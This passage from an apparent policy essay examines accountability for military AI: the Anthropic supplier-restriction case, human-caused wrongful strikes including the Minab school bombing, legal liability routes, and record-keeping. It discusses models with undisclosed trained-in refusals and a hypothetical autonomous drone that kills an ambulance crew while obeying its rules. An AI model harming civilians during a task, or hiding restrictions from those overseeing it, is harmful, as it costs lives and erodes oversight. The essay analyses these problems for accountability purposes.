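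Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

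The main argument against supplier limits is that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but not a company's managers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said after the ruling that no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Supplier limits could also cause a pilot's death if a choice an engineer made years earlier prevents the software from firing at a missile heading for a crewed fighter.

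On the other hand, manufacturers routinely set limits on how their products are used. An engine maker states the temperature above which its engine may fail, and an air force that ignores that limit does so at its own risk. An AI company may likewise know better than its customer where its model is unreliable. Supplier limits can also offer some protection while the government is rewriting its own rules, and if the government dislikes the terms, it can buy from another company.

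If the contract states a limit, the government can decide whether to accept it before buying the system. But if engineers have trained a restriction into the model and testers have not found it, the weapon has a safety defect, however good the reason for the restriction. An approval procedure should therefore require suppliers to disclose every such restriction and deliver a fixed version of the model that they cannot alter remotely. Testers should look for refusals as carefully as for wrongful attacks. The June memorandum already calls for contracts that stop any company from disabling or materially changing a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

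The Pentagon could have dropped Anthropic as a supplier without restricting what other contractors use. The Pentagon's defenders can reply that a component deep inside a contractor's software may be as dangerous as one the Pentagon buys directly. But if disclosing a restriction can get a company excluded from defence work, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about their own models' limits. The officials who approve weapons need that information. Supplier limits are weak protection for civilians anyway, because a competitor can accept terms that one company refuses.

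## Holding people to account after a wrongful strike

A weapon that has passed every test and review will still sometimes kill the wrong people. Critics of machine pilots fear that nobody would be held responsible for such deaths. A human pilot who kills civilians or friendly troops can in principle go to prison, but human error often leads to much lighter consequences, as four American strikes show.

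### What happened after four human mistakes

On the night of 17 April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw gunfire near Kandahar, Afghanistan. It came from Canadian soldiers training at the Tarnak Farm range. He asked permission to fire his cannon, and a controller told him to hold fire. Seconds later he announced that he was attacking in self-defence, and dropped a laser-guided bomb that killed four Canadians and wounded eight. American and Canadian boards investigated. The US Air Force charged Schmidt and his flight leader, Major William Umbach, with involuntary manslaughter, assault and dereliction of duty, but later dropped the manslaughter and assault charges. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction at a hearing outside court, reprimanded him and fined him about 5,700 dollars, roughly a month's pay. Umbach received a reprimand and retired.

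On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship shelled a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the hospital was on the no-strike list. The military's own investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. It prosecuted nobody, and MSF did not get the independent inquiry it asked for.

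On 29 August 2021, the crew of a Reaper drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours, believing he was carrying explosives for an attack on the airport. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

In the most recent and much deadlier case, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) counts 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, a total of 156.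 Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, as a military facility. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff cuts had also reduced Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody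 from the team reviewed the site.

The missiles seem to have worked. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. People had selected the wrong building before launch, so more precise guidance would not have spared the school.

The mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. It concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* also reports that the mission found the United States had relied on unverified intelligence about a senior commander at the site. The Pentagon officials described an old classification that nobody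 had corrected. The two accounts could both be true, but different people would be responsible for each failure. The US government rejects the mission's report.

In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate the strike on an Iranian school (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Officials say the report has been almost complete for months. By October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was still unpublished on 27 November. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by keeping the investigation open.

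Nobody in the three closed cases went to prison. Schmidt was the easiest to punish, because he dropped the bomb himself after a controller had told him on a recorded channel to hold fire. At Kunduz and Kabul, several people each made a smaller mistake, and they mostly received administrative punishments or none. With software, decisions are spread across even more people, including some who finished their work years before the strike. A government that promises to make machine pilots "as accountable as human pilots" should therefore explain whether it means that the same rules will apply or that wrongful strikes will lead to similar punishments.

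### Four routes to liability

The International Criminal Court can convict a pilot of the war crime of attacking civilians only if there is proof that she intentionally directed the attack at them. An honest mistake about the target is normally a defence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also counted recklessness, where the attacker knew the risk and attacked anyway. Carelessness alone is not enough for this crime, but it can amount to dereliction of duty under US military law.

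If software chose the target, the operator may never have seen it. A prosecutor would have to show that when she activated the weapon, she knew it would attack civilians or recognised a serious risk that it would. If she approved a specific target, her legal position is closer to a pilot's, but she can still argue that she reasonably trusted software her air force had tested.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes she did not order. A prosecutor must prove that forces under her effective control committed a crime, that she knew or should have known about it, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

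Software cannot commit a crime, so command responsibility does not apply unless a human subordinate committed one. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to treat the commander as the attacker and prove her own intent or recklessness, which is harder than proving that she should have known about a subordinate's crime. A commander could therefore be easier to convict for a massacre by her soldiers than for one by her drones. A government could close this gap by making it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon without the checks that a careful commander would make.

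A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, even if no guilty individual is identified. Using an AI pilot changes little, because the state is responsible for its armed forces' use of any weapon.

A reasonable mistake may not break the law of armed conflict, in which case the state owes nothing. Courts in one country also usually refuse to hear claims about what another country's forces did in war. The International Court of Justice upheld this immunity in 2012, even for Nazi crimes in Italy. Iran says it has begun proceedings over the Minab school strike in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). A Tehran court held a first civil hearing in late November, but its judgment would be difficult to enforce elsewhere.

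States sometimes pay compensation without admitting liability. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, or about $250,000 per person, to the families of 248 Iranians killed when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down their airliner in 1988. Iran had taken their case to an international court. After the Kunduz strike, the US military offered families about $6,000 for each death.

A claimant suing the manufacturer normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier has a strong defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed claims by families of the airliner's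 victims against the government and the companies that built the ship's combat system, holding that American law did not allow such claims over wartime combat.

Defects are also harder to define in software. If a buyer accepts a program that misidentifies 1 in 1,000 contacts, a single misidentification does not show that the program is defective. The claimant would need evidence that the developer had overstated the program's accuracy or concealed a weakness. After Minab, Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government had the main duty, but added that users' expectations often differ from the contract. A contract for targeting software should therefore state what the software does not check, and operators should learn this in training.

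### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that some future weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible, whatever the courts did. He imagines an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. His argument runs as follows:

1. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths. Sparrow thinks fighters owe their enemies at least this much.
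2. A truly autonomous weapon learns from experience and makes its own choices, so its makers and users cannot fully predict them.
3. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the users about this, because some unpredictability comes with autonomy.
4. The commander did not choose the target. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame her for its choice.
5. The machine cannot answer either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
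6. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make enough of their own decisions that an officer cannot fully control them, but it would be unfair to hold them fully responsible.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into an area with civilians has already done something wrong when she launches it, like a driver who sets off knowing that her brakes may fail. This answers Sparrow well when the weapon is unpredictable, but less well if testers have shown that the weapon attacks 1 in 10,000 harmless contacts, while pilots attack 1 in 1,000. Sending it may then be the responsible choice, even though it will eventually kill someone by mistake.

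People already accept some deaths of this kind. If a missile's fin jams through no one's fault and the missile hits a house, most people would call it an accident. Recognition software that labels a lorry as a radar is much closer to a jammed fin than to a soldier who decides to bomb prisoners, even though Sparrow could object that a fin makes no choices. His argument therefore seems stronger as a warning about future machines than as a description of present ones.

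Others reply that several people can share the blame. At Minab, they could include the people who left the old classification in place, those who ran the rushed planning and those who cut the civilian-protection staff. But each person's share may then be too small for anyone to act on. One person can also take too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for the failures of a system they barely controlled. An operator with four jets and a few seconds for each contact would be in that position.

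Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Investigators would then at least know who was responsible. This arrangement seems fair if responsibility means explaining the strike and perhaps resigning. Imprisoning someone for an error she could not have foreseen would be much harder to justify.

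### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that criminal law is a poor fit for harm that nobody intended, which civil law routinely handles by making someone pay the victims. She proposes making states liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual had a guilty mind.

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 already works in a similar way. A state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

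If states had to pay only for civilian deaths caused by autonomous weapons, they might choose human pilots even when human pilots kill more civilians. Suppose human pilots would kill 20 civilians during a campaign and machine pilots would kill 10, and each death caused by a machine cost the state $1 million. The state would save $10 million by using human pilots, and 10 more people would die. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extends the idea of making states pay to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. This would remove the incentive to choose human pilots to save money.

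States that expect to fight have little reason to accept a scheme of no-fault payments, and a rich state might pay rather than take more care. Payments also don't provide much of what victims want. ABC Color reports that a father whose son died at Minab wants to know how and why a military with such advanced technology attacked the school. He also wants an apology and a trial. No-fault payments would therefore work better alongside investigations than in place of them.

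### A drone that obeyed its rules

Suppose a country at war sends a machine-piloted drone to hunt enemy reconnaissance drones in an area closed to civil traffic. The drone may fire at them unless its operator stops it. One night an air ambulance with five people aboard and a failed transponder enters the area to avoid a storm. The software labels it an enemy drone with 97 per cent confidence, above the required 95 per cent. The operator has eight seconds to veto the shot and does not. All five people die, although the drone stayed inside its approved area and followed every rule.

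| Who | What they knew | What they could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The label, the score and a blurred infrared picture | Dereliction, if she was not watching or the picture clearly showed an ambulance |
| Commander | Storms had pushed two medical flights into the area that month | Leaving the area and the veto arrangement unchanged |
| Reviewing official | The software had made no errors on 3,000 test contacts, but only 12 were light civilian aircraft | Approving it for an area where such aircraft fly |
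| Developer | The software was often overconfident about small civilian aircraft | Concealing this, if the company did not disclose it |
| State | All of the above, plus the ambulance's flight plan, which a civil aviation office had received | Failing to take feasible precautions |

None of these people is likely to be guilty of a war crime, because none meant to attack civilians. If the commander had heard that an ambulance would fly that night and changed nothing, a court might find her reckless. On the facts in the table, the strongest case against an individual is for dereliction, and it is as strong against the reviewing official as against the operator. Even after twelve trials without an error, the error rate for light civilian aircraft could be above 20 per cent.

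If the developer reported the overconfidence in writing and the official left it out of the conditions for use, most of the fault shifts to the official. If the developer did not report it, the developer loses much of its legal protection, at least in a court that will hear the case.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because its own aviation office had the information that would have prevented the attack. It could not easily argue that connecting the two offices was impossible. The analyst's note about Minab was likewise in a system that the target planners did not use. If the ambulance had filed no flight plan, testers had tried the software on thousands of light aircraft, and no medical flight had ever entered the area, the state might have broken no rule. In that case, the families would receive compensation only as a favour or under a scheme like Crootof's.

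### Records for an inquiry

Investigators could fill in that table only if somebody had kept the evidence. For each attack, they would need

- the raw sensor data, from first detection to impact;
- the exact software version, including what it had learned in training;
- the rules loaded at the time, and any changes during the flight;
- every human input, with its time and a copy of what the person's display showed;
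- the confidence scores for all the labels that the software considered, and the threshold for firing; and
- the messages that the link carried or lost.

The scores for rejected labels matter because a second-place score of 40 per cent for "civilian aircraft" should have worried someone. The copy of the display shows whether the operator had a chance to notice it.

Airliners carry one recorder for cockpit audio and another for flight data, both in cases built to survive a violent crash and an hour of intense fire. The recorder on a drone that lands safely needs less protection. Ten hours of video at 20 megabits per second takes up 90 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. A drone that crashes or is shot down also needs a protected recorder, with the data encrypted in case the enemy finds it.

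A cockpit recorder captures what the crew said but not what they thought. Similarly, a learned program's log shows how it labeled a target, but not a reason that a person can easily follow. However, investigators can rerun the same version of the program on the same sensor data, then add a transponder reply or sharpen the picture to see whether it still fires. They couldn't rerun the decision of the pilots who shot down the Black Hawks in 1994. Rerunning the program this way only works if it always gives the same output for the same input, or if the log includes any random numbers it used.

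The records also have to reach someone independent. The Soviet Union kept the flight recorders from Korean Air Lines Flight 007 for years before investigators received the recordings. An air force could send a digitally signed copy of each attack's records to an office outside the chain of command within hours of landing, so later changes would be obvious.

A missile destroys most of its own evidence. Soon after the Minab strike, the munitions researcher N.R. Jenzen-Jones said investigators would generally examine weapon remnants to find out who was responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Remnants can identify a missile and often its owner, but they rarely show why it hit a particular building. At Minab, the explanation survived in databases because people had chosen the target before launch. When a munition chooses its own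 target, much of the explanation is on board and is destroyed in the explosion.

The launch crew can at least keep a copy of the software and the rules they loaded. The munition can also transmit its final picture, label and scores before impact. A 200-kilobyte file takes 16 seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second, so on a link that slow the munition would have to start early or send a smaller picture. Jamming may block the transmission, and the signal may reveal the munition's position. An air force could also have another drone film the attack, and keep some unused munitions from the same batch for investigators to test. If an air force can do none of this, it should not let the munition choose targets where civilians may be present, because nobody could later establish what went wrong.

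Operators may hide mistakes if every record can lead to punishment. The US Air Force already separates safety investigations, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, from accident investigations, whose reports it normally publishes. Investigations involving AI pilots could be divided the same way, with the safety findings going to an incident repository like the one the Senate committee has proposed. Confidentiality in the safety investigation should not become a reason to withhold the accident report.

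### What the UN elements say about accountability

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting of the convention that the elements the group adopted in September 2026 include measures on responsibility and accountability. The draft discussed in March kept the group's 2019 principle that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, and referred to a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed that principle but argued that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

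The principle rules out the defence that the machine did it, but it does not help a court choose between the operator, the commander and the official who approved the weapon. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in a body of law that binds states and people but not machines (bdnews24, 2026). Russia and the United States consider the existing law sufficient.

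Human Rights Watch pointed out that the final text dropped traceability, so a state could accept full responsibility for its autonomous weapons and still keep no record of why one fired. Until states agree on a stricter rule, each government has to require such records itself, preferably as a condition of arming the weapon, because nobody can recover the missing data after a strike.
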